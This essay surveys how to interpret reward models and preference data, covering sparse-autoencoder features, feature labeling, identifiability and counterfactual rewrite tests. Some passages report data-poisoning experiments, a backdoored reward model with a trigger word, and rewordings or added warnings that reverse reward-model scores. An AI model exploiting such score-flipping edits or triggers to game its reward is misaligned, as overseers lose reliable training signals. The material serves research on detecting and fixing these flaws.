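Equal accuracy is weaker evidence of underdetermination than it may appear, because two systems that are each right about 66% of the time could disagree on as many as 68% of the pairs. If they did, examining those pairs might favour one constitution over the other. The judges may also account for most of the accuracy in both cases. Half of the principles on DeepSeek's list each applied to no more than 2.3% of the training pairs, and half of GPT-4o-mini's each applied to no more than 6.7%. The 66% score measures a constitution and its judge together, and an explanation of PRISM's annotators should not rest on either list.

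### Principles paired with decided cases

Legal systems have long experience with general rules that don't settle particular disputes. Caputo argues that AI developers should borrow one of their solutions and accompany each principle with cases that show how to apply it. Caputo draws on three legal theorists. H. L. A. Hart held that general words have a core of clear meaning and an uncertain fringe, so a judge must sometimes make a fresh choice, which later courts treat as part of the rule's meaning. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should choose, from the interpretations that fit past decisions, the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein emphasises analogies between cases. People can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the principle behind it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

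A team at the University of Washington had already proposed using cases in this way. They took questions from a legal advice forum and asked experts which details would change how an AI should respond, such as the user's location or whether a vulnerable person was involved. A language model then varied those details to produce new cases, and members of the public judged possible responses to them. Caputo, who began working with the team after writing most of the essay in 2024, would also let the public choose the principles. A language model would generate borderline cases for each principle, people would decide them, and developers would use the decisions as fixed points. Higher-order principles, such as protections for minorities, would help settle conflicts.

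In the rice example, a case decided in favour of response A would rule out the majority vote, but it would not show whether accuracy always comes first or only when someone's health is at stake. A second case could compare two wedding toasts, one stiff but correct and the other warm and detailed but wrong about the year the couple met. If people prefer the warm toast, accuracy does not always come first. Decided cases are labelled comparisons, so they constrain a principle only as far as they vary the relevant attributes. Developers can choose cases that vary those attributes and publish the reasons for each decision, which gives decided cases an advantage over ordinary preference data.

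Caputo recognises that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a model needs some guide to which similarities matter. Hart's example was a boy whose father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells him to do the same. The boy can't tell from the act alone whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under his seat. A principle about showing respect would help him, but Hart also observed that rules of interpretation use general terms that themselves need interpreting. Kripke's sceptic raises the same objection to anyone who cites an instruction to prove that they meant addition. Developers can benefit from cases without answering the sceptic, because a few well-chosen ones can still rule out the misreadings that matter in practice. Caputo calls for experiments to find out how many are needed.

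### Do detailed rubrics reduce the ambiguity?

Developers can also replace a broad principle with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that may carry points and may apply to only one prompt. Points specify how to combine the criteria. If accuracy is worth 3 points and detail and friendliness 1 each, the warning about the rice wins 3 to 2. If accuracy is worth 2, the responses tie. The rubric makes the weighting visible, which is an improvement over leaving it to a judge model, but its author still has to justify the numbers.

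Buyl and colleagues argue, but did not measure, that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but may leave more comparisons in which no principle favours either response. Adding principles to cover those comparisons is, they argue, likely to create new conflicts. Clifford and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because their refinement often added exceptions and conditions. The added detail seems to have made the principles easier to combine but slightly harder to apply. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose by 5 points, while agreement between different models on which response a principle favours barely changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because of GPT-5.4-nano.

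The five rules that He et al. rewrote became much less ambiguous with only a few extra words each and no list of specific criteria. Three of them seem to have improved because the new wording gave a clearer default for responses unrelated to the rule. A rubric could likewise state what a judge should do when a criterion doesn't apply, which is the question on which refinement made models agree less.

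A criterion written for one prompt can be almost impossible to misread, such as "warns that reheating may not make the rice safe" for the rice question. Most judge models would probably agree on whether a response does that. But the rubric's author has already interpreted what accuracy requires in this case, and any mistake the author makes becomes part of the label. A response can also meet the criterion by adding the warning after three paragraphs of reheating instructions. And a reward model trained on thousands of such rubrics still receives only scores. If most rubrics for health questions give points for a warning, the model may learn to reward warnings even when the accurate answer is that there is nothing to worry about.

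## Interpreting the features inside a reward model

A reward model trained on health rubrics might reward accuracy or merely reward warnings, and its training labels may fit either. But once training ends, the network is fixed, and researchers can look inside it to see what it computes. They first have to divide its internal activity into features, which they can do in more than one way.

### One score, many sets of features

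Suppose a score is w · φ, where φ lists the activity of each feature and w lists the weights. Take any invertible matrix A, replace φ with Aφ and adjust the weights to match. The score stays the same:

w · φ = (A⁻ᵀ w) · (A φ)

A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. For example, let φ contain accuracy and length, with weights (2, 0). The same activity can be described by two other features, accuracy plus length and accuracy minus length. Their weights are (1, 1), because the two features add up to twice the accuracy. The model ignores one feature in the first description but weights both equally in the second. Both descriptions give every possible response the same score, so no preference label can be evidence for one over the other.

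Choosing between them takes a further assumption. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose training enforces this by adding a penalty on total feature activity to the reconstruction error. Suppose every response is either accurate or long, but never both. Representing a response takes 1 unit of activity if each attribute has its own feature, but 1.41 units (0.71 of each feature) if the features lie along the two diagonals. The penalty therefore favours separate features for accuracy and length.

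If accurate responses are always long and long responses are always accurate, sparsity instead favors a single feature for the combination, which needs 1.41 units, over separate features, which need 2. The autoencoder will then tend to merge the two attributes, even if the network computes them separately. The features that sparsity favors therefore depend on how often attributes occur together, which is a fact about the texts as much as about the network.

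Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention two more complications. Autoencoders assume that features are directions that add together, but some research suggests that not all features are. A specific feature can also displace a general one. If a dictionary has a feature for the word "lion", its feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion", because training favors using fewer active features. A reward model's accuracy feature might stay inactive on correct arithmetic because an arithmetic feature already covers it. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't reward accuracy in mathematics.

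### A reward model with one weight per feature

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model, SARM, around a sparse autoencoder in three steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder on hidden vectors from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model reading about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, in the hope of capturing the meaning of whole passages.
2. They discarded the layers above the middle one, put the autoencoder's encoder in their place, and gave each feature one weight.
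3. They froze the encoder and trained the weights, together with the layers below the encoder, on the Skywork preference pairs.

The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Making the reward readable therefore didn't make it less accurate at this size.

However, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the trained encoder, but that still beat two of the conventional 7.5-billion-parameter models in the comparison. In a smaller version of SARM, dictionaries with 8 to 32 times as many features as the hidden vector has dimensions all scored between 62.5 and 63.9, so the scores also give little reason to prefer one division into features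 over another.

The third step can also change what the features mean. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activations of the original Llama 3. Preference training then changed the activations that reached the encoder, and the preference loss did not require features to keep their earlier meanings. The features therefore have to be labeled using examples from the finished reward model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

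The signs of the weights often fit the labels. A feature that GPT-4o labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled "Ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.00071. But one of the three sample texts for "Ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask more questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the samples for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". The labels don't show how those two features differ.

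Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the score. They picked the feature whose activity best separated chosen from rejected responses in a set of safety pairs, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of scores for all other responses barely moved.

Part of this selectivity is guaranteed, because changing a feature's weight can't affect responses on which the feature is inactive. But the feature was chosen on one dataset and was active on the right responses in another, which is informative because it wasn't guaranteed. We can't tell from this result whether the feature represents protecting people from harm or declining politely.

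### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

SARM's features come from general web text. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead started from finished reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the models' activity. To find the features that matter for safety, they gave each one a score:

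s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activity on chosen responses, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, and a rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03. Without C, the rare feature would get the maximum score of 1.

GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's rating matched a human's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2. Both raters saw the same examples, so their agreement shows that they interpreted the examples similarly, but not that the examples represent the feature.

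The top feature, number 1472, illustrates the problem. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score of 0.59 means that it was at least 3.9 times as active on chosen responses as on rejected ones, in data where annotators were choosing the safer response. It may be active when a response names a harm in order to refuse or criticise it. Another feature, headed "harmful or unsafe content", was more active on rejected responses. In one of its two printed examples, the rejected response refuses to explain a "backstab" move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The label "needless refusal" would fit that example much better.

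The researchers used the 32 features to choose training pairs for two experiments. In the first, they corrupted a small share of the preference data and trained new reward models. With 5% of the pairs corrupted, the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed about the same. Corrupting the same number of random pairs left safety accuracy at 92.8%. When the researchers chose pairs by the reward model's scores instead, safety accuracy fell to 77.7% and chat accuracy fell from 89.4% to 57.5%.

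Second, they used the features to find the pairs that least supported safety and removed them from the data. Removing 4% of the pairs this way raised the smaller model's safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after random removal. For the larger model, the figures were 96.5% and 94.3%. These gains are modest, and removing more pairs didn't reliably increase them.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the features, as a group, identify pairs that matter for learning about safety, but almost no evidence that the individual labels are correct. The features would have selected the same pairs even if GPT-4o had described every feature wrongly, as long as it still rated them all as relevant to safety.

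Shi and colleagues tested one feature's effect more directly by multiplying its activity by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. This confirms that the feature influences the score mainly in safety conversations, but it doesn't show which aspect of those conversations the feature responds to.

A third design, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses an autoencoder to build a reward model that needs little compute. It leaves the language model unchanged and selects 128 features that are active more often on chosen responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It measures how far each hidden vector points along these 256 directions, and a small trained network turns the measurements into a score. Because this network can combine the measurements in complicated ways, no feature has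 a single weight that shows its effect on the score, unlike in SARM. Accuracy was 94.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.6% on pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Random directions still gave 93.0% and 90.7%. A hidden vector evidently contains so much information about these preferences that almost any 256 directions can predict them well, so the model's accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions are concepts.

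### Scores that reverse when the meaning stays the same

If a score stands for accuracy, rewording two answers without changing their content shouldn't reverse their order. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, calls such reversals preference instability. The researchers began with pairs that four reward models ordered correctly and changed them in three ways:

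- GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response to which the score was most sensitive, and repeated this until the order reversed.
- The researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one.
- In a model that someone had deliberately trained on poisoned data, they added a meaningless trigger word to the prompt.

In one example, the better answer to a question about the signing of the Declaration of Independence was 2 August 1776, and the worse one was 4 July. The reward model preferred the July answer after the researchers added a warning that the August answer might be harmful or misleading and a statement that the July answer was helpful and safe.

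Some of these changes alter the meaning a little. A warning is a claim about the answer, and an unjustified one makes the response worse. In a paraphrased reply to someone who drinks to feel better, a sympathetic opening became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". People might still prefer this reply to the alternative, as the study's definition requires, but its tone could justify a lower score.

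The study attributes the problem to "unstable features", which help predict preferences in ordinary data but change sharply when someone rewords the text. To find them, the researchers encoded the responses with a sparse autoencoder and trained a small classifier to separate original pairs from reversed ones. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF pairs, the classifier was 94.6% accurate on one Skywork model with the autoencoder's features, but 50.9% accurate with the raw hidden vectors, which is no better than guessing.

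This contrast doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder found the right features. The researchers averaged over all the tokens in a response. Averaging raw vectors can erase a brief change at one word, while an autoencoder detects the change at that word before the averaging. The classifier could also succeed by recognising GPT-4o's wording, since GPT-4o had rewritten only the reversed pairs.

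Suppressing the features better tests whether they cause the reversals. The researchers suppressed the ones whose activity had risen most after the changes. As a second remedy, they learned a correction to the score from all the features. The table gives results for HH-RLHF. "Repaired" is the share of reversed pairs that returned to the correct order, and "kept" is the share of unchanged pairs that stayed in the correct order.

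| Model and change | Suppression: repaired | Suppression: kept | Learned correction: repaired | Learned correction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 8B), paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B), added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Poisoned model, trigger word | 95.1% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 97.7% |

The explanation works very well for the trigger word, where suppressing a few features undid nearly all the reversals and caused little other damage. For paraphrases, suppression repaired fewer than a third of the pairs, so the chosen features probably account for only part of the problem. Suppressing the paraphrase features also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%, and that of a Skywork model based on Qwen from 83.0% to 59.6%. Features that change when someone rewords a response may therefore still help the model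 recognise good responses.

### How a feature gets its label

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5, but showed it only texts that activated the feature. To notice that a description is too broad, GPT-4o would also need to see texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

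Detection scoring corrects for this. A language model reads the label and a mixture of texts, and predicts which activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score in their dictionaries was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

A label can score 0.72 even if it does not fit more than half of the texts that activate the feature. For example, a label that correctly excludes all 100 inactive texts but fits only 44 of the 100 active ones scores (44 + 100)/200, or 0.72.

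Labels based on the strongest examples are especially likely to have such gaps. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on 20 responses, all calculations, and an activity of 1 on 980 responses of many other kinds. A language model that sees only the top 20 will label the feature "calculations". But the other responses account for 980 of the 1,180 units of activity, and so 83% of what the feature adds to scores across the dataset. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports a mild case. The tokens that most strongly activated one feature included "think", "formula" and "remember", which suggests problem-solving language, but the feature was also active on common function words. The paper calls the problem-solving interpretation suggestive and doesn't claim that the feature causes reasoning.

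Labels based on what activates a feature can also fail to describe what the feature does. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote one description of the texts that activate a feature and another of how the language model's output changes when someone alters the feature. For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions differed in meaning. Information-based theories of content would therefore often assign such features different contents than use-based theories would. In SARM a feature only adds to the score or subtracts from it, but in a conventional reward model later layers may change its effect on the score.

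A good detection score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and the feature labels could still score highly. Random weights preserve some information about which words are in the text, so a feature of a random network can reliably respond to a comma or a common word. For a reward model, researchers need separate evidence that the feature affects the reward.

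### Whether dictionaries agree

If a network had one correct set of features, autoencoders that differ only in their random seed should find it. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds.

Larger dictionaries gave different results. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and matched each feature in one with the closest feature in the other. They counted two features as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one of 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match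 in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features had convincing labels. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. Shared features had better labels on average, but a researcher who trains one dictionary can't tell from a good label whether another seed would have produced the same feature.

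Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. It was lower for dictionaries with more features. It was higher for designs that penalise total activity than for those that keep a fixed number of features active, the type SARM and SAFER use. A larger dictionary may also replace one feature with several more specific ones. "Harmful advice" might become separate features for fraud, hacking and violence, and the training signal doesn't determine which level of detail is right.

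To see which features recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and matched their decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced the second group but didn't eliminate it. Features recurred more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

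The features that rarely recurred also mattered less. Removing four times as many of them still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the recurring features. Their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This is reassuring for anyone interpreting a reward model's most important features, but the experiment measured importance for predicting text. A feature that matters little for predicting the next word could still have a large effect on the reward model's score.

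The unstable features differed individually between dictionaries but occupied much the same region of the space of hidden vectors, so they were not simply noise. The researchers showed how this can happen by creating 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions and placing 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane up differently, which is the same ambiguity as that of the matrix A, confined to one plane.

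This problem has a partial workaround when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries. The part of the vector that lies in the plane contributes the same amount to the score whichever features a researcher uses to describe it, so it is safer to report that total contribution than the weights of individual features.

Recurrence across seeds is a useful check. Very few of the random network's features reappeared, so this check identifies a problem that good labels did not reveal. But recurrence can't establish that a feature corresponds to one concept. If accurate responses are always long, every run may merge accuracy and length into the same feature, which would then recur across seeds.

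### Several mechanisms for one network

Even a correct list of features would not explain how the network uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that feature analysis describes each layer's activity in isolation, while behaviour often depends on how components interact across layers. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a given behaviour.

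*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether such explanations are unique by the field's own standards. It considers two strategies. In one, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. In the other, they propose an algorithm and search the network for activity that matches its steps, checking that interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. Neither gave a unique answer in the paper's experiments. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

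Redundancy is one way this could happen in a reward model. Suppose the network estimates accuracy in two separate places and uses the higher estimate. If the two estimates are always equal, either part alone reproduces the score, so both qualify as "the accuracy circuit". Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tries each in turn might conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake. A stricter standard mentioned in the paper requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which should at least eliminate some of the candidates.

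### When theory guarantees that concepts can be recovered

Some theorems state conditions under which data determine the underlying concepts. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, note that earlier results for linear representations recover the concepts only up to a linear transformation, which is exactly the freedom to choose A. They prove that comparing different classes of data removes this freedom.

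They assume that an unknown function f turns hidden concepts z into observations x = f(z), and that each class affects only some of the concepts. For a reward model, x could be a response and each class could be a source of responses. The table shows an invented case with three sources.

| Concept | Source P | Source Q | Source R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | affected | – | affected |
| Warmth | – | affected | affected |
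| Length | affected | affected | – |

The main condition, structural diversity, requires a set of classes for each concept. Exactly one class in the set must affect that concept, and the others must together affect all the remaining concepts. P and Q form such a set for accuracy, because P affects accuracy while Q affects warmth and length but not accuracy. The same pair works for warmth, and P and R work for length. If accuracy and length depended on exactly the same sources, no set would work for either. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry, which cannot be used to separate the two traits.

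When the conditions hold and data are unlimited, a model recovers each concept separately if it reproduces the distribution of observations in every class and has no more links between classes and concepts than there really are. The concepts can come back in any order, and each can be on a different scale, possibly reversed, so that high values of the accuracy variable mean inaccurate. The recovered variables are also unlabeled, so someone still has to work out which one is accuracy.

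When structural diversity fails, the theory still provides partial guarantees. For any two classes, it can separate the concepts that only one class has from those of the other class. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the predictions on synthetic data and found plausible concepts in images, such as the sleeve length of a pullover and the heel height of a boot.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy with text. The function f must be invertible, so two responses with identical wording can't differ in any concept. A claim that was true last year and is false today violates this if accuracy is a concept. The concepts must also be independent within each class. If longer answers from the same source tend to be more accurate, the theorem no longer guarantees that accuracy will be separated from length, however many sources a developer adds.

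## Testing an interpretation by altering responses

Even if accuracy and length go together in every source of responses a developer can find, a researcher can separate them by editing responses. If a reward model's score tracks accuracy and not length, cutting a response's padding while keeping all its claims should leave the score unchanged. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one of the same length should lower the score. These tests use only the model's scores, so they don't require deciding how to divide its internal activity into features.

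### The average effect of an attribute

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses without editing them can suggest a preference for length that the reward model doesn't have. Suppose a model gives 2 points to accurate responses and 0 to all others, regardless of length. If 80% of the long responses are accurate but only 40% of the short ones, the long responses average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8.

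Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define what such a comparison ought to measure:

average effect = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here y₁ is a response with the attribute and y₀ is an otherwise identical response without it. Only one of the two exists in the data, so someone has to write the other. The result also depends on which responses a researcher averages over. For example, shortening long answers may lower the reward only slightly even if lengthening short ones raises it a lot.

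An average can also hide how attributes combine. The invented feature F adds 2 points to responses that are accurate, confident in tone, or both. Changing either attribute can have the same average effect under F as under a rule that gives 1 point for accuracy and 1 for confidence.

| Response | Accurate or confident | One point for each |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident | 2 | 2 |
| Accurate, hesitant | 2 | 1 |
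| Wrong, confident | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0 | 0 |

If all four kinds of response are equally common, accuracy and confidence each have an average effect of 1 point in both columns. But correcting a confident falsehood adds nothing in the first column and 1 point in the second. To tell these interpretations apart, a researcher has to report the effect of accuracy separately for confident and hesitant responses.

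### Rewriting each response twice

A language model can write the missing version of a response, but it often changes more than the requested attribute. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, corrects for this with a second rewrite:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the response to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the result to restore the attribute, again changing nothing else.
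4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the responses.

The calculation leaves out the original response's score. To show why this helps, the researchers chose an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that start with one. GPT-4o corrects typos even when not asked to. The table gives the scores of two of these reviews.

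| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Vowel's effect, original and first rewrite | Vowel's effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The typos lower the score by 2 points, and comparing the first review with its rewrite wrongly attributes this difference to the vowel. Averaged over both reviews, the vowel's estimated effect is −1.0 with a single rewrite and −0.05 with the double rewrite. GPT-4o also changed the second reviewer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend, but she is an ex-girlfriend in both rewrites, so any effect of that change also cancels.

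The cancellation rests on two assumptions. The rewriter must produce the same mix of side effects whichever way it changes the attribute, and those side effects must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. Let a be the attribute's effect on a response, and let s₁ and s₂ be what the side effects add to the two rewrites. Each difference is then

a + s₁ − s₂

Since s₁ and s₂ have the same average, only the average of a remains.

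One of the printed examples seems to break the first assumption. When asked to make a response's sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed a list of what a criminal justice degree can offer into a list of what it cannot offer. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again. The negative version is probably also false, and the falsehood appears in only one of the two rewrites. RATE would therefore attribute the whole drop to sentiment.

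RATE did well in tests where the researchers knew the correct answer. As they added typos to a larger share of the words, the naive comparison and the single rewrite produced increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also tested a sentiment classifier, whose scores should hardly depend on length, and changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed with the mix, while RATE's stayed near zero.

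With real reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases of an earlier model, including its bias towards length. By RATE's estimate, the new model improved less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

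It is too early to dismiss length bias. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o lengthened a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives and tidied it up, which raised the score from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o then shortened the new version, the score fell to 0.163, so by RATE's estimate, length accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.04 gain. But the shortened version still explains its first point in more words than the original did. If GPT-4o often fails to undo its own lengthening, RATE will understate the effect of length.

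*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs in which one response exaggerates a single feature, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The models it tested, including judge models, preferred the more verbose response 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. Padding differs from adding detail, although both make a response longer, so "rewards length" is an incomplete description without specifying what the extra words contain.

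### Harmless edits as a baseline

Even a precise edit can mislead, because a model's output may change after any edit to the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows this with language models that answer questions. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

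Some researchers argue that every edit changes wording as well as the attribute of interest, so experimenters should compare it with an edit of about the same size that changes only wording. In one of their tests, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. Comparing a small targeted edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the attribute's effect, and comparing a large edit with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

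Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study which had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five ways of measuring the change. Only 5 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of a paraphrase of the same size, and all 5 involved colourful language in the smaller model. In another benchmark, on high-stakes decisions about people, describing a person as Black had shifted the larger model's log-odds by as much as 1, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size.

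Some effects still exceed the paraphrase baseline. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. In professional biographies, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5, although it rarely changed the model's final choice. A null result is weaker evidence because some paraphrases may alter the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too demanding, and because the medical datasets were small. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that an effect may exist but they could not distinguish it from the effect of paraphrasing.

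The same comparison works for reward models, and scores make it easier because they show small changes and their direction. Suppose removing "I think" raises a response's score by 0.3 points, while rewording another short phrase moves it 0.3 points up or down at random. We can't learn anything about hedging from one such response, but over 200 responses the random changes would average to within a few hundredths of a point of zero, so an average rise of 0.3 from removing "I think" would be a real effect. If rewording has a consistent effect of its own, the researcher can subtract it. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions from a supplied text. It measures how much performance drops when the answer is masked, and subtracts the drop caused by masking a different span.

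Checking only whether a score rises or falls also requires a baseline. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation passed if adding the behaviour it named raised the lower score and removing that behaviour reduced the higher one. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35–38% of the time. Explanations from smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. But edits that moved the scores up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time, so these rates should be compared with the pass rate of harmless edits.

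### Attributes that can't vary alone

Some attributes can't change while everything else stays the same. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, give the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. They distinguish an attribute's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect is the difference an attribute makes when other attributes change with it as they usually do, so for optimism it includes part of the effect of positive emotion. The isolated effect is the effect of optimism alone, which *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text.

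Helpfulness is harder to test this way than optimism. An answer about descaling a kettle can become more helpful by being more relevant, more complete, clearer or more correct. If a researcher holds all of these fixed, there is nothing left to change, so the isolated effect of helpfulness is undefined and even a better rewriter could not measure it. A claim that a score tracks helpfulness can only mean that it tracks some combination of these attributes.

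The rewriter's instructions help determine which bundle of attributes changes. Reber and colleagues note that the instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" would produce different rewrites and so change different attributes. A reward model could respond to one set of changes and not the other. Sometimes an instruction barely applies to the text. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A change in score after such a rewrite would be weak evidence of how the reward model responds to sentiment in ordinary questions.

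Natural effects also depend on which texts are used. If helpful answers are long in one dataset and short in another, a score that rewards only length will appear to reward helpfulness in the first and penalise it in the second. Lin and colleagues found that the effects of linguistic attributes on whether readers judged a comment to be hate speech differed significantly between social media sites. A claim about the effect of helpfulness should therefore specify which set of responses it describes. Testing a component of helpfulness is usually more informative, for example by checking whether the score rises when a sentence about the kettle replaces an equally long sentence about toasters.

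Accuracy is easier to isolate, at least for simple facts. Changing a correct "1912" to "1921" makes an answer wrong without changing its length, tone or apparent precision. If the score falls reliably over many such edits, but not when an edit replaces one correct detail with another, the model is responding to more than the appearance of accuracy. If the score doesn't change, the model may be rewarding the presence of a date, or it may not have learned the correct one.

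### Searching for misjudged responses

All these tests start from an attribute that someone has thought of. Exhaustive token search avoids this for one-word answers by trying them all, but nobody can try every paragraph. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose attributes and then test them:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
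2. A language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring answers.
3. A second model makes small edits to add or remove each attribute, and the reward model and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions.
4. The researchers keep the attributes that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least, have a language model propose variations on them, and repeat the tests.

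An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but the judge picks the version with it less than half the time. For the final tests, the researchers used rewriters from three companies, so that one rewriter's side effects were less likely to explain a result.

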